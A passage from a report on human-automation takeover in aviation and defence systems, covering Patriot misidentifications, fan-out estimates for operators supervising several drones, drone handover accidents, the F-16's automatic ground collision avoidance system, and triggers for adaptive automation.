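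Trusting a system too little can be as deadly as trusting it too much. Bode and Watts contrast Patriot with the cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew disregarded correct information from its instruments before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Operators therefore need to know which outputs are unreliable and in what conditions. It would have helped a Patriot crew most to know that a descending friendly aircraft with a failed IFF could look like an anti-radiation missile.

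### How far more time would have helped

The explanations can be tested by asking what would have happened if one factor had been different. The British board answered much of this question for the Tornado shootdown. The answers about training and about the F/A-18 shootdown are inferences from the published accounts.

| Change | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Working Mode 4 IFF | Would have prevented the launch | Probably little effect, because the software was following a missile that did not exist |
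| Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Would have made the error less likely | No effect, because the false track was a ballistic missile |
| Data link to headquarters | Would probably have helped the crew recognise the aircraft | Little effect, because headquarters gave the order |
| Training on known weaknesses | Might have made the crew doubt the symbol | Might have stopped the director from giving the order |
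| More time before the launch | Would probably have prevented it, if the crew had waited | Would have helped only if the director had realised that a launch was coming |

Misclassification contributed to both losses, but in different ways. The software classified the Tornado as a missile because its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have. In the F/A-18 case, the software reported a missile that did not exist, which was a separate fault that needed its own correction.

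The value of training is more disputed. *Machine Failing* argues that more experienced operators probably would not have reduced the risk much, because they would still have lacked the time and information to overrule the system. This is persuasive for the Tornado if experience means only more hours at the console, but less so for the F/A-18, because the director needed to know only that a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire.

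The board found that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. This is the best evidence that more time would have helped, though it would have done so by giving the software more data, whether or not the crew used the time to think. But the crew would have had to go against their training and hold fire while a missile seemed to be coming at them. If the missile had been real, waiting might have killed them. The Times reports that Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground forces during the war, but the crew could not have known that on the third day of air strikes. Commanders were better placed to weigh the threat in advance and tell crews when to hold fire.

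Extra time helps little if operators misread the information they have. The crew of the Vincennes had about four minutes between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire, four times as long as the Patriot crew, and still mistook it for an attacker. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the director would not have understood the order any better after a longer wait before it. With a pause between the order and the launch, the director might have realized what the order meant in time to stop the launch, provided that the screen showed a launch was about to happen and the director could cancel it.

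## One operator supervising several uncrewed aircraft

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had one threatening track to deal with. A person supervising several uncrewed aircraft may receive a takeover request from one while still busy with another, and the aircraft that sent the request has to wait. Takeover time therefore affects both how many aircraft one person can supervise and whether that person can save a given aircraft.

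The US military wanted one person to supervise several aircraft because its drones needed so many people. An MQ-1 Predator, an armed surveillance drone, needed a pilot and a sensor operator at any one time, and often a separate crew near the runway for take-off and landing. Crews also seemed to have attention to spare. Tvaryanas (2006), in *Human Factors Considerations in Migration of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operator Control*, a review for the Air Force, cites a study in which 92% of Predator operators reported moderate to total boredom. But their reactions slowed by 7 to 18% over an eight-hour shift, and an operator who is idle for most of a flight may still not have enough time when two aircraft need help at once.

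### How many aircraft one person can serve

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University proposed a simple estimate for robots of any kind. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, imagine a robot that travels on a compass heading until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Neglect time is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention, which for this robot is the time until it stops. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going properly again. (Olsen and Goodrich prefer "interaction effort", because nobody can observe exactly when a person is thinking about a particular robot.)

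Each vehicle takes up a share of the operator's time equal to the interaction time divided by the sum of the two. Fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can control, is one divided by that share:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose an aircraft can fly unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's attention. The operator attends to aircraft A until second 20, B until 40, C until 60 and D until 80. By then A has flown alone for 60 seconds and needs attention again. The operator can therefore manage four aircraft, three of which fly unattended while the operator works on the fourth.

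Either doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time would raise the estimate from four to seven. In practice the two affect each other. A more capable robot may need longer instructions, which can cancel the gain. A designer can also lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot, but the robot then does less. People who distrust a robot check on it before it needs them, which shortens the neglect time they allow.

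Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of vehicles. The operator has to choose which vehicle to help, find out what is happening to it, plan a remedy and turn the plan into commands. Olsen and Goodrich thought finding out what was happening was probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were. Each switch creates a small out-of-the-loop problem, because an operator working on aircraft B has not been following aircraft A. Software can direct the operator to the aircraft that most needs help, but an operator who doesn't know why the software chose it may take longer to understand the problem.

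### Adding the time an aircraft waits

The estimate assumes that the operator turns to each aircraft the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added two delays. An aircraft may wait in a queue while the operator finishes with another, or it may wait because the operator has not noticed the problem. Their version is

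fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 10 seconds of waiting, the example becomes 60 / (20 + 10) + 1, so the operator can manage three aircraft instead of four.

Waiting time covers the delay in noticing a problem, but Cummings and Mitchell counted the time to rebuild awareness of the aircraft as part of interaction time. They could tell from the cursor when an operator had selected an aircraft, but not when the operator had understood its situation. Takeover time therefore includes all of the waiting time and the part of the interaction time before the first command.

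The formula suits delays from unnoticed problems better than delays from queues. An unnoticed problem wastes both the operator's time and the aircraft's, but when an aircraft waits in a queue, the operator is doing useful work on another one, which the formula has already counted as interaction time. Queues also get longer as aircraft are added, so a waiting time measured with four aircraft may not apply to two or eight. Cummings and Mitchell offered the result only as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control, not as a prediction.

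Fan-out is a generous upper limit because an operator at full fan-out never has a free moment. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example without waiting, each aircraft takes up 25% of the operator's time, so the operator could supervise at most two without exceeding 70%.

The formula also uses average times, but several aircraft may fail at once. In an invented example, an enemy jams the satellite navigation of all four aircraft at the same moment, and the operator needs 20 seconds to deal with each. The operator finishes with them after 20, 40, 60 and 80 seconds. If each aircraft has a time budget of 45 seconds, the operator saves the first two but is too late to save the other two. A designer who expects simultaneous failures has to compare the time budget with the time until the operator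 finishes with the last aircraft.

Researchers still use fan-out. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for controlling drone fleets, describes fan-out as the measure for estimating how many drones one person can handle.

### What happened with four aircraft

Cummings and Mitchell tested their version in a simulated attack on enemy air defences, with funding from Boeing, the Office of Naval Research and the research organisation Mitre. Twelve people, nine of whom had some experience as pilots, each supervised four aircraft. The aircraft followed a prepared plan, and the operator changed routes and schedules when something unexpected happened. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13.

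Three people worked at each of four levels of automation.

| Level | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule in a table |
| Passive | Showed the same schedule as a coloured timeline |
| Active | Also highlighted busy periods ahead and proposed changes |
| Superactive | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds |

Most of the delay came from problems that nobody had noticed. They added an average of 264 seconds, apparently per session, compared with 35 seconds in queues and 82 seconds of interaction. In the busier session, they made up 72% of the total delay.

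When Cummings and Mitchell added the measured waiting times to the formula, the estimated number of aircraft one operator could supervise fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of automation. The smallest drop, 36%, was at the superactive level, where software handled arming and firing and the operator, a human on the loop, had little routine work. Operators at this level still failed to notice when an aircraft needed a new route.

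The active level gave the worst results, and operators using it could not effectively control their four aircraft. The software warned them of busy periods ahead, and they became so absorbed in smoothing these out that they lost track of the aircraft. Accepting one of its proposals sometimes created a new conflict elsewhere in the schedule. Idaho's intermediate level also proposed remedies but did little harm, perhaps because it drew attention to a quantity that was already drifting, whereas this software warned of problems that might never occur.

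With only three people at each level, one unusually slow operator could change the result. The overall difference between levels in how long problems went unnoticed was not statistically significant, but the increase in the busier session was significant. The simulation also ran several times faster than a real strike, so problems arrived faster.

The largest figure is also hard to interpret, because the researchers treated a problem as unnoticed if the operator left it alone and was not engaged in any other task. An operator who had seen the problem and was studying the map without touching the controls would probably have counted as unaware. The aircraft waits just as long in both cases, but a louder alarm would help only an operator who had not noticed the problem.

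### Why other experiments give other numbers

In simulations that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, one person controlled from 1 to 12 aircraft. Much of this range reflects differences in what the person had to do. Tvaryanas describes an experiment in which operators redirecting missiles in flight coped with 8 to 12 missiles but performed worse with 16. A missile that flies itself and occasionally needs a new target has a long neglect time and a short interaction time.

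Operating a camera is far more demanding. When researchers had one Army operator both fly the aircraft and search for targets, the operator concentrated on the targets and neglected the aircraft. The Air Force therefore separated the two jobs when it tested a control station for several Predators. One pilot flew four aircraft while four sensor operators each worked a camera. Feedback from the tests suggested that fast-changing tasks might need a second pilot. The station thus needed five people, or six with a second pilot, compared with eight for four ordinary two-person crews.

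### When an aircraft changes hands

An overloaded operator can pass an aircraft to someone else. Tvaryanas suggested training specialist teams to take over damaged or malfunctioning aircraft, so that the original operator could return to the others. This shortens the queue, but the specialists have not been watching the aircraft they take over.

Drone crews were already used to handovers, which many long flights required. A signal relayed by satellite can take a second or more to arrive, which is too slow for landing an aircraft by hand. Crews near the runway therefore handled take-off and landing, and passed the aircraft to a distant crew for the mission. The mission could also outlast a shift, in which case one crew handed the aircraft to the next.

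Tvaryanas found no experiments on handovers between drone crews, so he looked at research on air traffic controllers. In one experiment, controllers performed markedly worse for the first five minutes after taking over. The drop was about half as large when they first worked alongside the previous controller or watched and listened to the traffic. The controllers needed far longer to perform well than to accept control, as do drivers steadying a car after a takeover.

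Tvaryanas also cites a study in which nearly half of air traffic controllers' errors came within 30 minutes of taking over. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if controllers usually worked for an hour before a break, about half of their errors would be expected in that time anyway. Predator mishaps caused by operators also clustered early in the duty period, which he took as a sign that they too made more errors soon after taking over.

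In *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, a study for the Federal Aviation Administration, Williams (2006) found problems with transfers of control in almost every type of drone. In one case, a maintenance worker switched off the autopilot of an Army Hunter and forgot to turn it back on. The first pilot flew the take-off by hand, so he did not discover that the autopilot was off. The pilot who took over next needed the autopilot, but did not notice that the aircraft was descending and could not save it.

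In another case, an Army crew sent a command to stop the engine of a Shadow drone that had been damaged on landing. The drone never received the command because its antenna was broken. The same control station then took control of a second Shadow in flight. The software was still waiting for an acknowledgement, so it sent the command to the second aircraft and brought it down. Williams concluded that in most of these accidents the receiving crew did not know how the system was set.

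The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated a similar case, the April 2006 crash of a Predator B near Nogales, Arizona. The aircraft belonged to US Customs and Border Protection, a civilian agency. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) describes a control station with two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. Either console could fly the aircraft. Each had a lever whose middle position closed the fuel valve if that console was in control. Otherwise, that position locked the camera's aperture, and the camera operator normally left the lever there.

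The pilot's console froze during the flight, and he switched control to the camera console. He did not use the checklist, which included moving the lever forward first, so switching consoles cut off the fuel. He saw that the aircraft was losing height but not why, because the second console was not showing engine data on its main display and every fault sounded the same tone. The investigators found that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly identified the problem. The aircraft came down within 100 yards of a house but injured no one.

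The transfer of control was almost instantaneous, so a short takeover time would have been no protection. As in the loss of the F/A-18, an action meant to improve safety had an effect that the person did not expect. An Altair, a closely related aircraft, had lost its engine during a similar switch in July 2004, but its crew restarted it. One proposal after the Nogales crash was to block any transfer while the levers on the two consoles were in different positions. Williams had gone further, suggesting linked stations that copy every setting from the old console to the new one.

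Checklists can help during a handover, but they also take attention. In June 2016, a crew in Nevada took control of an MQ-9 Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, from the crew that had launched it. The aircraft hit the ground 2 minutes and 36 seconds later, according to the U.S. Air Force accident report. Air Force Times reported that the new pilot had set the power too low for level flight and then missed the signs of a stall while distracted by the handover checklists. Following the checklist would have prevented the Nogales crash, but the Nevada pilot needed to fly the aircraft first and finish the checklist afterwards. Software that matched the settings at handover would leave less to check in both cases.

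Investigators also blamed a handover for the loss of a Predator in Afghanistan in 2009. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that both operators had focused too narrowly while a pilot in the war zone and one in the United States exchanged control.

A crash soon after a handover can have a cause unrelated to the takeover. In August 2017, a Predator in Turkey pitched down 27 seconds after its launch crew had handed it over. Air Force Times' *Electrical failure caused Predator's 2017 crash in Turkey* (2019) reported that an electrical failure had jammed part of the tail. The timing was a coincidence, and the launch crew had seen no sign of trouble before the transfer.

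The accident statistics do not show how dangerous handovers are. Aviation Today (2005) describes an Air Force study that found human factors in 133 of 221 US military drone mishaps between 1994 and 2003, or 60%. A Pentagon study had put the share due to human error at 17%, so the result depends heavily on what investigators count. Neither figure separates handovers from other causes. To calculate the risk, the Air Force would also need to count the handovers that went well, which must number in the thousands.

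### Ratios flown and ratios planned

The Air Force wants fighter pilots to direct uncrewed jets, which it calls collaborative combat aircraft. The pilot gives a broad order, such as patrolling an area, and software on the uncrewed jet decides how to carry it out. This should lengthen neglect time and shorten interaction time. In June 2026, the Air Force awarded production contracts to Anduril and General Atomics, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. The Air Force plans to have 500 of the aircraft ready for combat by 2032 and 1,000 in all. These fleet totals do not show how many aircraft each pilot would direct.

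The ratios that people have actually demonstrated vary widely.

| Test | Who was in charge | Uncrewed vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Predator control station, by 2006 | One pilot and four sensor operators | 4 |
| F-15E and F-16C with XQ-58 jets, by 2025 | The crews of two fighters | 4 |
| F-22 with an MQ-20, October 2025 and February 2026 | One pilot | 1 |
| F-22 with a YFQ-44A, October 2026 | One pilot | 1 |
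| OFFSET swarm trials | One supervisor | 100 |

FlightGlobal's *F-15E and F-16C fighters control four XQ-58s in US Air Force tests* describes the highest ratio among the fighter tests, an average of two uncrewed jets per fighter. An F-15E carries two people, so there may have been three people for the four uncrewed jets.

The F-22 should be the first fighter to work with the new aircraft, and every F-22 test in the table involved one pilot and one uncrewed jet. The pilot in the October 2025 flight used a tablet. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports that a General Atomics vice president admitted that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons was very hard. The company used a different interface for the February flight, with the autonomy software running on the F-22 itself.

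Fan-out assumes that the operator has nothing else to do. If flying the fighter takes half of a pilot's time, the pilot can supervise only two aircraft instead of the four in the worked example. If the pilot must also stay below the 70% limit, there is not enough time to supervise even one. Real uncrewed jets may need much less attention than those in the example, but the published accounts do not include the times needed to calculate this. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres or simulated combat tasks the YFQ-44A had performed.

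Several collaborative combat aircraft flew in formation for the first time on 26 October 2026, using software from Shield AI. According to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*, the company did not say how many took part. The flight is progress towards aircraft that can coordinate among themselves, but it does not establish a ratio of aircraft to supervisors without the number of each.

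The 100 robots in the table come from OFFSET, a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme that planned for swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering and operations, cites field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, but the measured workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold. The trials therefore showed that one person could supervise that many robots for a time, but did not show that a military unit should assign only one person to the job.

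A supervisor cannot look after 100 robots one by one. If each robot needs 20 seconds of attention at a time, the fan-out formula implies that it must run unattended for 33 minutes. The supervisor instead gives orders to groups, and a single command may direct dozens of robots. Fan-out was designed for independent vehicles, so it is of little use for such a swarm. But a supervisor who has to rescue one robot still faces the same delays in noticing and understanding its problem.

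Noticing that one aircraft has failed may be especially hard when there are many to watch. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) describes an experiment in which people watched seven-second clips of coloured drones flocking across a map. One drone was removed partway through, and participants were asked which colour had vanished. The paper notes that software could often report a real failure automatically, so the task measures how well people keep track of a swarm, not how quickly they would take over.

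Older practice is much more cautious. In 2019, DARPA described at least one operator per aircraft as the normal arrangement for military drones, according to *GURU*. US civil rules still require a waiver for one person to fly more than one small drone at a time. DARPA's CODE programme put one mission commander in charge of several cooperating aircraft, and some trials took place without communications or satellite navigation. An aircraft that has lost communications cannot send a takeover request or receive a reply, so its software has to keep it flying safely until the link returns.

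## Automatic ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control from the pilot, whereas in the cases so far a person takes control from a machine. It does this because a pilot who has fainted or become disoriented may not respond before the aircraft hits the ground. The software flies the aircraft for a few seconds and then returns control to the pilot. The Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, developed the system over three decades. The Air Force began installing it in September 2014.

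The system is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to these accidents. Some pilots lose their bearings in cloud or concentrate too hard on a target. Others faint because the force of a tight turn drains blood from the brain. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) puts the total incapacitation after such a faint at 28 seconds.

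Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who fainted in a turn of more than 8 g, a force of over eight times his weight. His jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. With less than four seconds left, the software rolled the jet upright and pulled it into a climb. The instructor learned that the software had started the recovery only when he watched the cockpit recording.

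### Why warnings were not enough

Fighters already had systems that warned pilots when they were about to hit the ground. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues reported in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (1998) that pilots quickly learned to ignore the warnings or switched the systems off because so many were false. A warning also can't help an unconscious pilot, and a disoriented pilot may respond by steering the wrong way.

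In 2003, Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the Air Force's case for the system. Shapiro reports that the earlier analysis lacked flying hours, so Mapes obtained them and reanalyzed the pattern of accidents. He concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because the pilot reacted too slowly or could not react. The same year, the Secretary of Defense ordered the services to halve their accidents. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) reports that a Pentagon study then found that the rate of ground collisions had not changed despite many warning systems. The study concluded that fighters could meet the target only with automatic recovery.

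### How the software recovers the aircraft

The F-16 needs no extra sensors for Auto GCAS. The software repeats the first three steps below throughout the flight.

1. It finds the aircraft's position on a stored map of terrain heights.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, including a short delay before the controls take effect.
3. It compares this path with the terrain ahead. To simplify the comparison, it keeps only the highest point at each distance, which is cautious because that point may lie to one side of the aircraft's path.
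4. If the predicted path is about to touch the terrain, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
5. When the aircraft is clear of the terrain, it returns control to the pilot.

Two arrow-shaped marks on the pilot's display move toward each other as the aircraft approaches the point of automatic recovery, so an alert pilot can anticipate it. A pilot who realises they are disoriented can also start a recovery with a switch.

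The recovery may end before a pilot who has fainted is fit to fly, but the danger is limited because the aircraft is climbing by then and the software can pull it up again if it starts to descend towards the ground.

### Choosing the moment to act

An automatic system must pull up in time to prevent a crash, but pilots fly low on purpose, and they switch the system off if it interferes with their work by pulling up too early. In 1997, a US test team working with Sweden measured what pilots consider too early. Pilots dived towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which helped to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended.

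Researchers had previously defined a nuisance recovery by height above the ground. The 1997 team instead defined it by how long it began before the last moment at which a hard recovery would just clear the ground. Niedober and colleagues report that pilots accepted recoveries that began up to 1.5 seconds before that moment and considered earlier ones a nuisance. The same limit could apply to different aircraft because the last safe moment already depends on how well each aircraft can manoeuvre.

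These tests did not measure takeover time, because the pilots knew the ground was there and chose how much margin to leave.

The designers also used the 1.5 seconds as their allowance for error. The software starts the recovery slightly early in case the map, the aircraft's position or the predicted path is wrong, but the combined margin must not exceed 1.5 seconds.

Suppose an F-16 is flying at 200 metres a second in a 45-degree dive with its wings level. It loses 200 × sin 45°, or 141 metres, for each second of delay. The pull-up then uses more height. At constant speed, that height is

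(*v*² / *g*) × ln[(*n* − cos *γ*) / (*n* − 1)]

where *v* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *γ* is the dive angle and *n* is the strength of the pull in g. A 5-g pull uses 288 metres.

| Delay before the pull-up | Height lost during the delay | Total height needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 288 m |
| 1.5 s (limit for a nuisance) | 212 m | 500 m |
| 3 s (an invented response to a warning) | 424 m | 712 m |
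| 28 s (incapacitation after a faint) | 3,960 m | 4,248 m |

The table leaves out the time to roll upright and any change in speed, but the formula gives realistic heights. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes a 2021 activation in an F-22, a newer fighter, diving at 42 degrees and about 800 mph. The jet lost 2,790 feet before it levelled out, and the formula gives about 2,660 feet for a 5-g pull.

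Better warnings could not have solved the problem, as the third row shows. A pilot who needs three seconds to respond must hear the warning at least three seconds before the last safe moment. But an alert pilot attacking a ground target may intend to wait until 1.5 seconds before that moment and would hear a needless warning on every such dive, so no single warning time suits both pilots. Automatic recovery avoids this conflict because it does not have to allow time for a pilot to respond.

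Time is a better measure than height because an aircraft takes longer to lose the same height in a shallow dive. At 200 metres a second in a 10-degree dive, the aircraft sinks 35 metres each second, or about 52 metres in 1.5 seconds. A 50-metre error in the terrain map would use up nearly all of that 1.5-second allowance, whereas in the 45-degree dive it would use up about a third of a second. Accurate maps therefore matter most in shallow, low flight.

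### What the flight tests showed

An experimental F-16 had flown versions of the system since the 1980s. In *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* (2009), Mark Skoog, who managed the project for NASA, reports more than 2,500 automatic recoveries with over 40 evaluation pilots. He also reports that the system saved the test aircraft in 1995.

In 2009 and 2010, a joint team tested the design intended for the F-16 fleet at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The testers simulated each dive before flying it. The first flights left at least four seconds between the start of the recovery and the last safe moment. The testers then reduced the margin to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds, and stopped sooner if the crew became uncomfortable. Engineers on the ground could call off a dive.

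Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports about 1,600 recoveries in 141 flight hours. That is more than 11 an hour, so most of them must have been deliberate tests. The totals are therefore good evidence that the recovery works, but little evidence about nuisance activations.

The team tested separately for nuisances, meaning unnecessary pull-ups by the system. According to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*, the final flight went low through the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada to check for them. The Air Force later fielded the system, which suggests that the results were acceptable, but the published totals do not include a nuisance rate.

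A version for another aircraft needs its own tests of how well it prevents collisions and whether it intervenes inappropriately. The FAA, the US civil aviation regulator, sponsored such an evaluation of a NASA version tuned for a light aircraft.

### When it must not act

The designers decided that Auto GCAS must first do no harm, then avoid impeding the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. This order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off, and they lose its protection if they do.

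*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists requirements that follow from this ranking. The system must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly or with its nose too high relative to the airflow. It must also stay inactive if a subsystem it depends on has failed. These exclusions leave some dangers uncovered, such as hitting the ground short of the runway.

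According to the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, pilots insisted on final authority, so the test team initially let them override an automatic recovery at any time. However, the pilots who most need the system are also the most likely to steer the wrong way. Skoog said that the tests changed the team's view, because even a slight override in the wrong direction sent the aircraft through its minimum height.

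The requirements still allow the pilot to interrupt a recovery, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* confirms that the system has an override. A designer can reduce the risk by requiring an action that a confused pilot is unlikely to take by accident, such as pressing a separate switch. Researchers who study driving face a similar problem when they set a threshold for a deliberate steering input, although a mistake there affects only a measurement.

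### Saves, losses and aircraft without the system

The first save came when the system pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Lockheed Martin's page gives the same totals. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. In 2016, the Air Force expected the system to save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service.

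Counting a save requires judging whether the pilot would otherwise have crashed. Popular Science found that the Air Force Safety Center counted three saves in F-22s, while Lockheed Martin counted one. In one of the disputed cases, the system only sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the aircraft. The F-22 uses a simpler system than the F-16, with a minimum height set by the pilot, which makes its activations harder to interpret. Lockheed Martin has more data for analysing activations in the F-16.

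The totals also leave out any aircraft that had the system but still hit the ground, so they do not give a success rate. The Air Force Research Laboratory claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) makes the weaker claim that 98% is a design aim based on past accidents.

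Many F-16s still lack the system. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that roughly two-thirds of its F-16s had it. Older jets with analogue flight controls need new hardware before software can fly a recovery. Taiwan's upgraded F-16Vs are among these jets, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). One of them crashed into the sea on 6 January 2026, and Taiwan's defence minister hoped to equip the whole fleet by the end of 2027. A former instructor warned against blaming the crash on the missing system, because Auto GCAS relies on the aircraft's mission computer and would not have worked if the computer had failed.

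A month earlier, another Taiwanese F-16V pilot had fainted, and his aircraft had fallen from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before a wingman's repeated calls woke him. He survived because he had started high enough for a drop of about 4,270 metres, which is close to the figure in the last row of the table.

The Air Force began using the system in the F-35 in 2019. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026) reports that the Navy will install it in two types of carrier aircraft.

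### How pilots came to trust it

Many fighter pilots at first resisted software that could take the controls from them. Skoog, quoted in AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, described a "complete reversal" of opinion within weeks of the system entering service. He had spent years promoting it, so his account is not independent.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that their trust depended mainly on the system's ability to avoid false alarms. The pilots also liked being able to see an activation coming, and the recovery was one they had learned in training. According to Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight*, some had told Skoog, "Take me out of the loop." They accepted a system that did not wait for them because they reasoned that a pilot with only a split second left had already misunderstood the situation.

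In surveys reported by Niedober and colleagues, 65% of test pilots and 80% of engineers said the highest level of automation they would accept was one where the computer does the whole job and then has to tell the person what it did. The respondents had worked on the system and seen it succeed, so the result may not hold for ordinary squadrons.

Pilots can also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that some might fly more aggressively because they expect the system to save them, or use the display's marks to judge how close to the ground they can go. Either habit would use up the margin the designers meant for emergencies.

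### Why this danger suits automatic action

The software can calculate the danger from the aircraft's motion and a map. The ground does not move, no pilot intends to hit it, and nearly the same manoeuvre avoids it every time. The software does not need to detect whether the pilot is unconscious or distracted. An unnecessary pull-up usually wastes a few seconds and spoils an attack.

Avoiding another aircraft is harder than avoiding the ground, because the other aircraft can also turn. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), which describes newer safety software flown on an F-16, notes that the usual systems for preventing mid-air collisions warn the pilot and recommend a manoeuvre. Lockheed Martin and the US government have developed an automatic version for fighters, but it has to predict where both aircraft will go.

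Patriot crews also had little time, but their software had to identify an object from ambiguous evidence, and a mistaken shot could kill people. When there is less time than a person needs to take over, waiting for one may fail. This is also the argument for exempting fast defensive weapons from rules on human control, but it does not show that the machine will choose correctly. F-16 engineers could establish that separately by flying the recovery more than a thousand times and checking that the aircraft missed the ground.

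Engineers could not test a decision that depends on judgment the way they tested Auto GCAS. If an F-16's engine fails, the pilot may have to choose between trying to reach a runway and ejecting before the jet gets near a town. The right choice depends on the damage, the weather and how much risk to accept for people on the ground. Auto GCAS has no method for weighing these factors, and its record is not evidence that software could make the choice well.

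## Adaptive automation and who decides when control changes hands

Auto GCAS takes control without waiting for the pilot's approval, but only for a few seconds when an F-16 is about to hit the ground. Adaptive automation would move control back and forth between the operator and the system during ordinary work, depending on how busy the operator seems. Designers therefore have to decide whether the system may make these changes itself or needs the operator's approval first.

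### The adaptive loop

An adaptive system repeats three steps:

1. It measures something about the operator or the task, such as heart rate, pupil size, missed signals or the number of targets on a screen.
2. It converts the measurements into an estimate of workload.
3. It compares the estimate with set limits. Above the upper limit, the machine takes over a task. Below the lower limit, the machine returns one.

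The limits are hard to set. Suppose a system takes over a task whenever workload rises above 70 on a 100-point scale and returns it whenever workload falls below 70. If workload wavers between 68 and 72, the task may change hands every few seconds. A designer can prevent this by separating the limits, for example by taking the task at 75 and returning it at 55. Another remedy is to wait until workload has stayed above the limit for five seconds, but this leaves an overloaded operator without help for five seconds longer. If the time budget is 15 seconds, the wait uses up a third of it. (These numbers are invented.)

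### What Brookhaven found about triggers

O'Hara and Higgins, of the Department of Energy's Brookhaven National Laboratory, reviewed the research for the NRC in *Adaptive Automation* (2020). Like most researchers in the field, they count adaptable automation, in which the operator sets the machine's share of the work, as a form of adaptive automation. They compare several triggers, the conditions that cause that share to change.

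| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's command | The operator selects automatic control | Adds work, perhaps when the operator is busiest |
| Operator's state | Brain activity suggests overload | Signals are noisy and can change within seconds |
| Operator's performance | The operator misses too many targets | Performance has to fall before help arrives |
| State of the system, or an event | The reactor shuts down | Indicates the operator's workload only indirectly |
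| Combination | Either a command or poor performance | Little evidence on which triggers to combine |

O'Hara and Higgins concluded that adaptive automation generally improves task performance, with mixed effects on workload and situation awareness. However, many of the experiments could not show that the adaptation caused the improvement. In 2007, for example, Wilson and Russell used heart, eye and brain signals to decide when to help people controlling four simulated drones. Performance improved by 50%, but only in comparison with people who had no help, so constant help might have worked just as well.

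A 2003 experiment by Sebok and colleagues was a better test. Students did a tracking task, and one group received automated help when their brain activity indicated rising workload. A second group received help on the same schedule as the first, regardless of their own workload, and a third received it at random times. The first group tracked better and reported less workload than the other two groups, which suggests that the timing of the help mattered.

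In 2012, Kidwell and colleagues tested whether the person or the system should decide when the level of automation changes. Students supervised several simulated vehicles and either changed the level themselves or had the software change it according to their performance. They performed better and felt more confident when they decided, but they also had more work. The people at Idaho who could choose how much to delegate still recovered poorly from faults, so having the choice does not guarantee a good takeover.

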